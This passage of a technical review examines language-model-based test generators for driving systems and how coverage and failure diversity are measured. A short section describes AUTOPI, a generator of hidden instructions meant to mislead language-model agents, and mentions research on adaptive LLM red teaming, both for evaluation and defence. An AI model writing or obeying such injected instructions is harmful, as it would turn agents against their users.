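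The NNx result is the most dramatic in the table and the hardest to explain by the meaning of words, because GPT-5 nano also broke this requirement on its first try with the prompt that contained no names and no requirement. At least one of the six immediate successes therefore does not depend on the semantic information that the paper emphasises. Perhaps the violation lies at a natural first guess, such as the middle or the end of each range, which random sampling over several inputs would seldom hit. The paper does not investigate this possibility.

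The language model also takes time to run. On the transmission benchmark, one round took 81.8 seconds with GPT-5 mini and 4.4 seconds with a small open model, so the larger model added at least 77 seconds. For the speed limit, it needed 3.8 fewer simulations than FReaK. If FReaK's own calculations took no time, this would save time overall only when a simulation takes more than about 20 seconds, and here it takes less than 4.4. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore recommend the method for systems that are slow to simulate.

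### The model as search controller

Driving scenarios are harder to write as ten numbers. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) keeps the format small by describing where other cars are relative to the tested car. It uses a grid of nine positions, with the tested car in the center and positions such as "ahead" and "front-left" around it. Each scenario has two other cars and lasts up to 60 seconds. Every 10 seconds, each of these two cars receives a new target position and a speed between 0 and 60 miles per hour.

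A car that starts at the front left and then receives the position "ahead" will cut in. Meanwhile, the second car can move to the right-hand side and block the escape. Even without the speeds, two cars with six positions each allow $8^{12}$ combinations, or about 69 billion. The format is still easy to get right. In two experiments, each limited to 4,500 scenarios, 4,493 and 4,498 scenarios passed the validator. However, the grid can express only one kind of situation. Ghazal and colleagues tested highway driving on a single map, without intersections or pedestrians.

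The weaker of two language models, GPT-5 nano, is the Student and writes ten scenarios per round. Its prompt contains the results of the last ten scenarios and instructs it to produce frequent, early and preferably avoidable collisions and to vary the scenarios. The stronger model, GPT-5 mini, is the Teacher. When progress stalls, it writes a line of guidance for the next batch, for example to have one car converge on the lane ahead while the other moves inward.

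A rule decides when progress has stalled. Let $C$ be the share of the last ten scenarios that ended in a collision and $T$ their average time to collision, and let $C_0$ and $T_0$ be the same quantities when the search last made progress. The search counts as progressing only if both conditions hold:

$$\big(C \ge 0.9 \ \text{ or } \ C - C_0 \ge 0.02\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(T \le 12 \ \text{ or } \ T_0 - T \ge 1\big)$$

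Suppose the stored values are 80% and 20 seconds, and the next ten scenarios give 90% and 19.5 seconds. Both have improved, but the time has fallen by only half a second and is still above 12 seconds, so the rule calls the Teacher. The stored values do not change until both conditions hold.

Ghazal and colleagues intended the Teacher to intervene infrequently, but the rule called it in most rounds. In runs of 45 rounds, its guidance shaped 78% of the scenarios in one experiment and 90% in the other. The time target may be responsible, since the average time to collision stayed between 17 and 19 seconds.

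### Did the controller help?

The comparison includes two other generators. PAFOT uses the same nine-position grid but searches it with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. ChatScene is an open-loop generator that uses a language model and assembles scenarios from retrieved pieces of Scenic code. All three tested the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator, so the results concern a simple controller rather than a commercial driving system. With the tested car travelling at 60 miles per hour, the averages over ten runs were:

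| | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios ending in a collision | 91.1% | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Time from start to collision | 17.4 s | 22.4 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 128 | 162 | 42 |

The second row gives the time that passed before the crash, not the time to collision in the usual sense. A short time does not mean that testing was faster overall, because Ghazal and colleagues did not measure how long the language models took or what they cost.

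PAFOT's lead in collisions per simulated hour was not statistically significant in this experiment. It was significant in the second, where the tested car drove 20% slower and PAFOT averaged 197 collisions per hour, compared with 145 for Teach-to-Crash. Ghazal and colleagues attribute PAFOT's high average to a few runs that found nearly instantaneous collisions, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. In the second experiment, PAFOT's collisions took 25 seconds on average, with little variation between runs. At that rate, there would be only 144 collisions in an hour even if every scenario ended in one. ChatScene's three figures, by contrast, are almost exactly consistent with each other. PAFOT's hourly rate therefore needs to be explained before anyone uses it to rank the methods.

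The evidence for the Teacher is also weaker than it first appears. Teacher-guided scenarios produced 77% of all collisions in the first experiment, but they were also 78% of all scenarios. They ended in a collision slightly less often than scenarios the Student wrote without guidance (90.8% against 92.6%), and the second experiment shows the same pattern. The paper also reports 98 collisions per hour for Teacher-guided scenarios and 29 for the rest, but these add up to the overall rate of 128, allowing for rounding, so they mostly reflect how many scenarios each group contained.

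This does not show that the Teacher was useless either. The rule calls the Teacher when the search is going poorly, so its scenarios may come from harder stretches, and the Student might have done worse without it. Testing this would require running the Student alone for all 45 rounds. Ghazal and colleagues instead split the combined system's scenarios into two groups, which they acknowledge does not isolate the effect of the Teacher or the timing of its interventions. They also did not test the same model in both roles or a single stronger model doing everything, so they could not separate any benefit of dividing the work from that of using a better model.

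The feedback's contribution is equally uncertain. The Student receives the last ten results even without guidance, so both groups come from a closed loop. ChatScene is open-loop, but it also uses a different scenario format, and a grid that keeps two cars next to the tested car could raise the collision rate by itself. PAFOT is the fairest comparison because it uses the same grid, and the language models had a higher hit rate than it did. Teach-to-Crash also scored highest for diversity and avoidable collisions, which later sections examine, but the comparison left out BehAVExplor and DoFuzz, two search methods designed to find varied failures.

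### The model as diagnostician

A collision and its timing say little about what went wrong. One driving system may crash because it noticed a car too late, and another because it noticed the car in time but wavered between steering left and right. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, try to identify the cause first and then build scenarios around it. (They also argue that searches guided by a score alone can learn to exploit it, which a later section takes up.)

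SPHINX examines the driving system's neural network while it drives and calculates three warning signs for each video frame:

- The first is misplaced attention. An explanation method called CRAFT produces a map of the image regions that influenced the decision. The score is the share of this influence that falls outside relevant areas such as lanes and vehicles. If 70% falls on buildings and sky, the score is 0.7.
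- The second is uncertainty. SPHINX runs the network several times on the same frame with small random variations and sorts the resulting commands into bins. The score for each control is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of commands in bin $i$. If every run gives the same steering command, the entropy is 0. If half steer left and half right, it is 0.69.
- The third is unsteady control, measured as the size of the change in steering, throttle and brake from one frame to the next.

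SPHINX uses a weighted sum of the three to pick out suspicious frames, then groups neighbouring frames into short clips. A vision-language model labels each clip as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and describes the likely cause. A language model then plans a scenario meant to expose the same weakness, and ordinary code turns the plan into a simulation. SPHINX rejects or repairs scenarios that will not run, break the laws of physics, violate traffic rules or fail to reproduce the diagnosed problem. The driving system then trains on the accepted scenarios, and the process repeats.

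In one example, a car approaches on the wrong side of the road. The driving system keeps its steering nearly straight and its throttle slightly open, and brakes only in the last of the selected frames, with full force. The vision-language model labels the behaviour hesitant. SPHINX responds with scenarios that require slowing down early and paying attention to the oncoming car. After training on them, the driving system releases the throttle and brakes at about 40% well before the conflict.

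Do and colleagues report how often four driving systems completed difficult scenarios without an infraction, before and after training on scenarios from three generators. LLM-Attacker, one of the generators they compare theirs with, also uses language models in a closed loop.

| Driving system | Before | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
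| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

These differences are large, but they measure how useful the scenarios were for training. A generator could produce excellent training scenarios and still find fewer faults than the others, and Do and colleagues do not count the faults each one found. The test set pools scenarios from all three generators, so each retrained system has an advantage on scenarios like those it trained on. That advantage probably doesn't fully explain the results. If SPHINX supplied a third of the test set and DAVE-2 passed all of that third, it must still have passed about 79% of the rest to reach 86%. But Do and colleagues do not report each generator's share of the test set or whether they excluded the training scenarios from it.

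The explanation maps do seem to identify what the network uses. In a 13-frame sequence, hiding the regions they highlighted changed the steering, while hiding random regions did not. But it is unclear whether the diagnosis caused the improvement, because Do and colleagues did not run SPHINX without it, for example by giving the planner only the video and the fact of a collision. The improvement could come from the planner, the feasibility checks or the repeated retraining.

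SPHINX also needs access to the driving system's internals, which outside testers often lack. Its traffic-rule check is not entirely consistent with its tests. The paper gives a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way as an example of a scenario the check should exclude, but wrong-way drivers are one of the five categories in the results.

### What the model adds to numerical search

LLM-Falsifier's prompt comparison suggests that the main advantage is knowing what the variables mean, and a larger study supports this. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on optimisation problems such as chip layout and database tuning. The agents could write and run code between attempts. On six practical tasks, restoring the names of hidden variables raised the average score from 0.465 to 0.595, on a scale that rewards finding good solutions early. Adding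 specialist knowledge as well lowered the average to 0.569; it helped on two tasks and hurt on two others, rather like the extra context in CC5. None of these tasks is a safety test, but the results suggest that naming the controls in the prompt is a safer choice than including a theory of where the system will fail.

A model in a closed loop can also rely on prior knowledge without using the results it receives. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models choose experiments in biology and chemistry, then shuffled the results among the experiments. The models did about as well as they had with the true results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in this comparison, averaged 59.4 hits on one genetic dataset with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones.

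More recent evidence points the other way. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) used DeepSeek V4-Pro to choose training settings for neural networks that approximate physical equations. The model's median first proposal, made before any feedback, beat 91.7% of random ones. But when they swapped the scores among earlier attempts, the next proposal changed by about as much as if one categorical setting, such as the learning-rate schedule, had been replaced. Rewriting the numbers in another notation had no comparable effect. The newer model evidently used both its prior knowledge and the results, although the experiment does not show that it used the results well. Because the earlier evidence came from different tasks as well as different models, a developer of a closed-loop test generator would do best to run the shuffling test on the generator itself. None of the three systems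 above includes such a test.

When models do use feedback, they tend to stay close to what has already worked. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three models unknown mathematical functions and a budget of 50 attempts. Each model's next proposal was usually close to the best point so far, even when the prompt asked it to behave like a more exploratory algorithm. On tasks based on physical systems, the models covered an average of 22% of the search space, compared with 71% for CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method. CMA-ES found the better solution in 60 of 100 tasks. On functions with many good solutions, the models won 82 to 18. In testing, a search that stays near its first success may find a collision quickly but then keep producing variations of it.

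These models could only propose points, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents could also analyse earlier results with their own code. Those agents beat the best numerical method on standard test functions, scoring 0.661 to its 0.592, even though the variables had no meaning the agents could use. The simple prompting loop may therefore partly explain the greedy search. LLM-Falsifier and Teach-to-Crash also use such a loop, and both rely on small models from 2025.

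Combining the two kinds of search is another remedy. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, built an early closed-loop tester and noticed that language models tend to produce round numbers. Asked to change 1.5, a model is more likely to answer 1 or 2 than 1.7, which makes it poorly suited to the small changes needed to turn a near miss into a failure. Their system therefore uses the language model to make large changes to ordinary scenarios, and makes small random changes to those already close to failing. With GPT-4o mini, it found more failures than MDPFuzz, a tester based on random mutation, on all five systems they tried. On a neural-network version of an aircraft collision avoidance system, it found 150 failures in 3,000 tests, compared with 56 for MDPFuzz. Adding the random changes also reduced calls to the language model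 by 5% to 56%.

Chen and colleagues obtained a similar saving by letting the agent begin and a numerical optimiser finish. This combination scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 when the agent continued to the end and 0.475 for the optimiser alone. Most of the agent's value in these tasks came from its early choices. A more expensive model does not necessarily make better choices. On their five-task comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs much less per task, scored 0.584.

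Familiarity with the benchmark could also explain some of the early success. The ARCH-COMP problems are public, and papers about them have circulated for years, so a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the systems or even of inputs that break them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did not test for this. Removing the variable names does not answer the question, because it removes both the clues to the benchmark and the ordinary meaning of the words. A better check would keep the names and change the system, for instance by giving the car a different engine and gearbox so that published solutions no longer work. The result for the speed limit is easy to predict, since anyone who has driven a car would try full throttle. The check would be more informative for requirements such as CCx, one of the Chasing Cars problems, which GPT-5 mini broke in all ten attempts and GPT-5 nano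 in only one.

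## Measuring how much has been covered

A generator that keeps producing scenarios similar to its first collision can produce hundreds of collisions and still leave most of a developer's list of situations untested. Testers detect such gaps by calculating coverage, the share of required situations that have been tested. Someone has to decide which situations are required, and the same tests can score 20% under one choice and 79% under another.

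Coverage cannot be measured as a percentage of all concrete scenarios, because there are infinitely many of them. Testers therefore divide the space of scenarios into parts they can count. Some measures have no known total. For example, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reviews a measure that counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres another vehicle performs. Nobody knows how many such sequences exist, so the count cannot be converted into a percentage.

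### Grid cells and combinations of features

The simplest way to divide up the possible scenarios is with a grid. Suppose a team describes each scenario by eight features, such as weather, light, road type and the gap between vehicles, and gives each feature five values. The grid then has $5^8 = 390{,}625$ cells. A suite of 1,000 tests covers at most 0.26% of them, and any other suite the team can run will have similarly low coverage.

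Combinatorial testing uses a smaller denominator. It looks at $t$ features at a time and asks which combinations of their values have appeared together in at least one test. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines total $t$-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that the tests cover. With $n$ features of $v$ values each, and no impossible combinations, the denominator is

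$$\binom{n}{t}\,v^t$$

For pairs in the example, this gives $28 \times 25 = 700$ combinations of values. Each test covers 28 of them, one for each pair of features, so covering all 700 takes at least $700/28 = 25$ tests.

In this case 25 tests are not quite enough. A suite of 25 would have to contain every pair exactly once, so each value would appear in exactly five tests. Each of the eight values in any one test would then appear in four other tests. None of those tests could share two values with the first, because that would repeat a pair, so the suite would need 32 other tests, and it has only 24. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, distinguishes orthogonal arrays, in which every combination appears equally often and which do not always exist, from covering arrays, in which every combination appears at least once and which always exist.

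The definition counts only valid combinations, so the denominator excludes a left turn on a straight road, which a car cannot make. *ComOpT* (2021) applies the method to driving and chooses each new scenario to add as many new combinations as possible. For example, after a sunny scenario with the car driving straight on a straight road, it proposes a rainy one with a U-turn at a T-junction, which adds three new pairs.

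Full pairwise coverage can still miss a failure that needs three features together. With two values per feature, four tests cover all 12 pairs:

| Test | Weather | Light | Other road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | car |
| 2 | dry | night | cyclist |
| 3 | rain | day | cyclist |
| 4 | rain | night | car |

A driving system that fails only when it meets a cyclist on a rainy night passes all four tests. Swapping "car" and "cyclist" throughout gives a new suite that also covers all 12 pairs, but its fourth test exposes the failure. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) requires that two test sets with the same coverage give similar results, within some margin. Pairwise coverage does not meet that requirement here. In the larger example, any three features have 125 combinations of values, so 40 tests leave at least 85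 untried, however well the team chooses the tests.

The remedy is to raise $t$, which requires at least $v^t$ tests. In the example, that is 125 tests for three features and 15,625 for six, or about 11 days at one minute per run. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* reports that all, or nearly all, failures involve no more than six factors. It gives the example of a fatal crash that involved four: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. It also cites an experiment on driving functions by Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in which three-way testing found every listed type of fault, while search-based and random testing did not always find them all.

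Those results depend on dividing each feature's range sensibly. If one of the five gap values stands for everything from 5 to 15 metres, six-way coverage can miss a fault that appears only between 11.3 and 11.6 metres. Even with $t$ and the divisions fixed, coverage can be reported in more than one way. NIST analysed a spacecraft test suite with 82 variables and found that it covered all the value combinations for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs.

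### Operating conditions and relations between road users

Developers usually take the features from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system has to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation within such a domain, and instead calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the design. Deciding which scenarios are essential still takes judgement.

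Counting a situation as covered after one occurrence can also hide how little evidence there is. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of driving into classes. Following another vehicle appeared in about 30% of segments and overtaking in 0.25%. Combining these two features with oncoming traffic and crossing pedestrians, each present or absent, gives 16 classes. Eight of them involve overtaking, and together those eight contain fewer than 300 segments.

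A list of conditions also leaves out how the road users relate to each other. "Junction, rain, three cars" could describe three cars in a queue or three arriving from different sides. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) turns each scene into a graph, with road users as points and relations such as "follows", "beside" and "oncoming" as the lines between them. It then searches the graph for 18 hand-defined patterns, such as the cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane.

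They used the patterns to compare 2,050 simulated scenes with 17,000 from recorded traffic. Cut-outs at junctions appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. The simulation also had gaps in values such as speed. When one car followed another with a third alongside, for example, there were too few cases with the third car travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. The simulated traffic came from a script with random variations, but the same comparison would work for scenarios from a language model.

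### Clauses of a traffic rule

Traffic rules can also define the total against which coverage is measured. Many rules require a car to do something when a particular situation arises, so a test that never reaches that situation provides no evidence about whether the car follows the rule. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules in formal logic based on Virginia's driving laws and lists the distinct ways each situation can arise.

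Where a rule contains "A or B", STADA, which does not use a language model, separates the cases of only A, only B, and both. One rule applies when the tested car starts to follow another too closely. At first, the car must fail to meet at least one of three conditions (being too close, in the same lane and behind), and a moment later it must meet all three. This allows $2^3 - 1 = 7$ starting configurations, four of which are physically possible. For each possible configuration, STADA builds a starting scene and chooses routes likely to make the rule apply.

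Saha and colleagues measure coverage in three ways. The table gives the results for TransFuser++, one of their two driving systems. "Single change" refers to configurations in which exactly one statement changes truth value.

| Denominator | STADA | Random traffic, ten times as many cars | ScenicNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 possible configurations | 12 (80%) | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| 13 single-change configurations | 11 (85%) | 5 (38%) | 1 (8%) |
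| 9 rules, at least one configuration each | 7 (78%) | 4 (44%) | 2 (22%) |

STADA leads on all three, and it passed the random baseline's final score within about 12 of its 80 simulations. However, eight of the 15 configurations come from two similar rules about following too closely, while only one comes from overtaking through the opposing lane. Including physically impossible configurations in the denominator would lower STADA's 80% to 57%.

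ScenicNL, the only generator here that uses a language model, scored poorly mainly because its code often did not compile. It used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, made one attempt per rule, and produced working code for three of eight rules. Saha and colleagues counted the missing runs as empty. The low score is therefore weak evidence about current models with a repair loop. ScenicNL also made an error that is harder for a compiler to catch. For a rule about stop signs, it generated arbitrary junctions, most of which have traffic lights in CARLA.

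The tested system also affects coverage. No generator covered overtaking through the opposing lane, because both driving systems stayed in their own lane even when STADA gave them a route that left it. All these figures measure only whether a situation arose, so a suite could cover every configuration without finding a failure, and one that found a failure in every test could cover only two configurations.

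### The region where the system fails

Testers who want to understand a known weakness can measure what share of the failure-causing inputs their tests cover. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) argues that the failures a search finds should be spread over the whole region of inputs that cause failures. Suppose a car mishandles cut-ins at gaps of 5 to 15 metres and speed differences of 5 to 15 metres per second. Dividing both ranges into steps of one gives 100 cells. A search whose 400 collisions all have gaps between 11 and 12 metres covers at most ten of these cells.

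Nobody knows the failure region in advance. Measuring it would require a fine grid of tests, which is practical with a fast simulator and two parameters but not with eight. The region's shape also affects how easily a search can miss it. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports that failure-causing inputs in ordinary programs often form contiguous regions, which evenly spaced tests will probably hit if the regions are large. Some failures, however, occur only at isolated points.

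### What the prompt requested and what happened

Because a run may not match its request, counting prompts can inflate coverage. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore calculate coverage at two later stages:

$$C_{\text{realized}} = \frac{|\text{requested} \cap \text{occurred}|}{|\text{requested}|} \qquad C_{\text{valid}} = \frac{|\text{requested} \cap \text{validly occurred}|}{|\text{requested}|}$$

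If a team requests 20 conditions, 16 occur, and 10 of those occur in at least one valid run, realized coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 50%. Cui and colleagues count a run as valid if it is plausible and isn't a duplicate or an artifact, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated map.

They tried the method on a simulator that generates camera images from text prompts. Of 360 requests, 304 led to complete runs and 56 to partial ones. With the driving system UniAD, 84 of 90 requests succeeded for runs of 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 for runs of 7.5 seconds. In another experiment, they had a pool of 1,219 events from a traffic simulator that does not use a language model, and picked 100 by different rules:

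| Selection rule | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| Combined (WM-Cov) | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone did little better than chance, and more than half of what it selected was worthless as evidence. The combined rule had a perfect record on artifacts, but this is less impressive because the rule penalises events that the labelling procedure has already marked as artifacts. In an audit of 141 events, the labels matched exactly only 41% of the time, mostly because of disagreement about which failures were duplicates, though there was no disagreement about artifacts.

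### Labelling runs cheaply

To count what happened, someone or something must label every run. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automate this labelling for 68 types of traffic conflict, from a taxonomy that road-safety researchers developed for human drivers. They used 10,000 labelled scenes from real driving to fine-tune a vision-language model, Gemma 3 12B, holding out 2,000 of them for testing. The model then labelled another 80,000 scenes, and a much smaller network, SCOUT, learned to reproduce its labels. SCOUT uses the internal features that the car's perception software has already calculated, so it does not process the video itself.

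SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a human. On one graphics card, all 90,000 scenes would take SCOUT eight days and the vision-language model 72. SCOUT also needs only 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 42.7 for the vision-language model.

SCOUT is only slightly less accurate than the large model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are reported, is 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. Yildiz and colleagues treat the reference labels as human, but most came from an automated tool designed by experts, so the scores measure agreement with that tool more than with people. Two of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The large model matched every label in 76.2% of scenes but agreed on only 84.5% of labels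 overall, which is possible only if about two thirds of the labels in the remaining scenes are wrong.

An average F1 score is also a poor guide to errors in coverage. Suppose one type of conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the labeller reports it by mistake once in every 10,000. It would make nine false reports, and a category with no tests would count as covered. This error is most likely to affect rare categories, and Yildiz and colleagues report accuracy only for four broad groups. A team could reduce the problem by having people check the few scenes that count towards each rare category. SCOUT's results also come from real recordings, so a team would have to measure SCOUT's accuracy on simulated runs before using it to label them.

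### Predicting what remains untested

Coverage can guide a search as well as describe it afterwards. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) combines a language model that proposes tests with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict results for untested inputs from results for similar ones. Gaussian processes also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger for inputs unlike any tested so far.

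The system under test was AirTrack, which detects other aircraft in camera images. The language model received five categories and chose one keyword from each:

- three times of day
- four levels of cloud cover
- six backgrounds
- four seasons
- five weather conditions

This allows 1,440 combinations. An image generator turned each choice into a scene, AirTrack processed it, and the Gaussian processes updated their predictions. In a set fraction of steps, such as 10%, the Gaussian processes overrode the language model's choice. These overrides helped the language model find separate groups of failures that it otherwise missed. Giving the language model the uncertainty estimates and letting it decide when to use them worked worse, partly because it sometimes repeated earlier tests.

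Martin and colleagues say that the overrides guarantee coverage of the defined input space, but this depends on what an override selects. They describe the selected input in one place as the one most likely to fail and in another as the most uncertain one. Only selecting the most uncertain input would push the search towards untested inputs. The method also uses one Gaussian process per category, so the models track individual keywords instead of combinations. Six tests are enough to use every keyword once, which leaves 1,434 combinations untested. The experiments with a simpler system fit this concern. They used a classifier of coloured digits trained without certain inputs, and AutoODD found the failures much faster when the missing inputs were a whole digit or colour than when they were ten random pairs of digit and colour.

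The denominator is also flawed, because 216 of its 1,440 combinations pair clear skies with heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm. It also omits any condition that the categories don't mention. A bird near the camera or dirt on the lens could make the detector fail in every test without changing the coverage figure. Martin and colleagues leave an open vocabulary to future work.

### When the generator also wrote the list

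A human expert defines AutoODD's categories. To save that effort, a developer can ask a language model to list the conditions worth testing and then ask the same model for scenarios that cover them. A hazard the model fails to generate, such as a mattress on the road, will be missing from both the list and the scenarios, so coverage can still reach 100%. A second language model may add some missing items, but models trained on much of the same text probably share many omissions.

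Comparing the generated scenarios with an independent source is a better check. Mühlenstädt and Bause's 18 patterns accounted for 62% of the road users in their two datasets, leaving 38% in situations the list did not describe. The same calculation would show how much recorded traffic a language model's list misses. The list could also be compared with crash reports or the taxonomy that SCOUT uses. None of these sources is complete (records, for instance, lack events that have not happened yet), but they are unlikely to have exactly the same gaps as the model.

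A coverage curve may level off because the language model keeps proposing similar scenarios, while much of the space remains untested. Changing the prompt or the generator and checking whether coverage starts to rise again would help detect this. The check is relevant to stopping rules such as the one Cui and colleagues propose, which ends a test campaign when recent runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, provided that some other conditions also hold.

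### Counting in the taxonomy used for generation

A coverage measure is partly circular when it uses the same categories that guided the generator. Generating one scenario per cluster of crash records, which Parashar and Fan describe as inherently assuring coverage, ensures only that every cluster has a scenario. Whether the scenarios cover the ways a car can crash depends on the clusters. STADA's evaluation has a milder version of the problem, because the other generators were measured against configurations that STADA had listed and they had not. Still, STADA's rules come from published law, and a separate monitor checks every generator's finished runs in the same way.

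Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, faced the same difficulty outside driving. Their generator writes hidden instructions meant to mislead language-model agents. It works through a taxonomy of 34 techniques and counts how many succeed. Three safeguards in their measurement method would also suit driving tests.

They label each successful attack afterwards from its text alone, ignoring the technique the generator intended, and label competing generators' attacks the same way. In driving, this would mean labelling the recorded run without seeing the prompt.

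They also compare generators at an equal number of successes, because larger samples reach more categories by chance. If each failure is equally likely to fall in any of 34 categories, 30 failures from a generator will reach about 20 categories on average, and 100 from the same generator will reach about 32.

Even with blind labels and equal samples, coverage is still measured against the taxonomy, which favours a generator built to work through it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore add a measure of diversity that uses no taxonomy, based on distances between numerical representations of the attacks. If a generator leads on coverage but not on this measure, the taxonomy may explain its lead.

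### Comparing coverage between papers

Parashar and Fan name the lack of a unified definition of coverage as a limitation of their work, and reviews of the field also show that definitions vary. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found 26 publications. The most common approach was to count requirements, while eight publications counted predefined scenarios and six counted situations the vehicle might face. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) still lists the same three criteria.

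Parashar and Fan's results show how much the choice of denominator can matter. Their road types, vehicle movements and presence or absence of roadworks can be combined in 54 ways. They considered 25 of these combinations permissible, found 14 in the crash records, and captured 11 in their clusters. Coverage is therefore 79% of the combinations in the records, 44% of those they considered permissible, or 20% of all 54.

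Reported coverage of 90% may therefore reflect less testing than reported coverage of 40%. To compare two generators, researchers would have to give them the same number of runs and count the results in the same categories, with the same rules for impossible combinations and invalid runs. They would have to run both generators again if the papers published only percentages. If the papers included recordings of the runs, anyone could recount the results, even using categories that neither team had considered.

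## Measuring how different the failures are

Two search programs looked for failures in a simulated parking agent, which is trained to steer a car into a free space. INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures per run, and its successor INDAGO-Nexus found 10. But INDAGO's failures fell into five groups, and those of INDAGO-Nexus fell into seven. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), who built INDAGO-Nexus without a language model, consider its result better. A developer repairing the agent would probably agree, because if a single fault causes a hundred collisions, repairing it removes them all, and ninety-nine of those simulations could have been used to look for other faults.

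Unlike coverage, which compares tests with a list written beforehand, diversity measures compare failures with one another. Someone still has to decide what counts as a difference. Developers care most about whether failures have different causes. Causes are hard to observe, so the measures compare things that are easier to observe, such as the description of the scenario, the text of a request or the path a vehicle took.

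### Distances between two failures

The Jaccard distance compares two sets of features. It is one minus the number of features the sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose one collision happens in rain, at night, on a motorway, when a car cuts in. Another happens in rain, at night, at a junction, when a pedestrian crosses. The collisions share two of six distinct features, so the Jaccard distance between them is $1 - 2/6 = 0.67$. Averaging this distance over every pair of failures gives the mean pairwise Jaccard distance of the set.

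This measure gives every feature the same weight. If the tested car mishandles all cut-ins, a cut-in on a wet motorway at night and one on a dry city street by day reveal the same fault, but their distance is 0.86 because they share only one of seven features. The mean distance also doesn't show how the failures are grouped. Fifty copies of one collision and fifty of a completely different one have a mean distance of 0.51, because just over half of the 4,950 pairs mix the two. A hundred distinct collisions would have about the same mean distance if each pair shared three or four features.

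For tests written as text, researchers often use embedding distance. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings, such as "car" and "vehicle", usually get similar lists. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. Tone and phrasing also affect the numbers, so a plain request to turn on the fog lights and a rambling, slangy version of it will be some distance apart, even if an in-car assistant fails to act on both for the same reason. A generator can therefore raise its diversity score by rewording a test it has already run.

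The length of the texts also affects the measured distance between them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared pairs of texts that a language model wrote for the same task. The average distance was between 0.24 and 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs, and about 0.20 for the longest third. A generator that becomes wordier may therefore appear less diverse even if its ideas vary as much as before.

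Two distance measures can also give different results for the same texts. In a second set of experiments, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained a model to write test inputs and found that the average embedding distance between them fell from 0.211 to 0.109. The Jaccard distance between their sets of three-word sequences stayed near 0.95 throughout. Two texts can express the same idea without sharing any three consecutive words, so the Jaccard distance started close to its maximum and could show little difference.

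For cars and drones, testers can compare the paths the vehicles took. Dynamic time warping matches the points of two paths in order, allowing a point on either path to match several on the other, and adds up the distances between matched points. If two drones take the same detour at different speeds, the total is close to zero, whereas comparing their positions second by second would make the flights look very different.

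A whole path includes a lot of uneventful driving. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares scenarios at the moment when the vehicles are closest, using angles that describe their relative positions. The paper's method uses no language model, but the problem it describes would affect a language model equally. A search can vary the starting conditions a great deal and keep arriving at the same dangerous moment. For example, a slower car might start 40 metres ahead in one scenario and 20 metres ahead in another, and both runs could end with the tested car hitting it squarely from behind. The two collisions may still have different causes.

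### Counting kinds of failure

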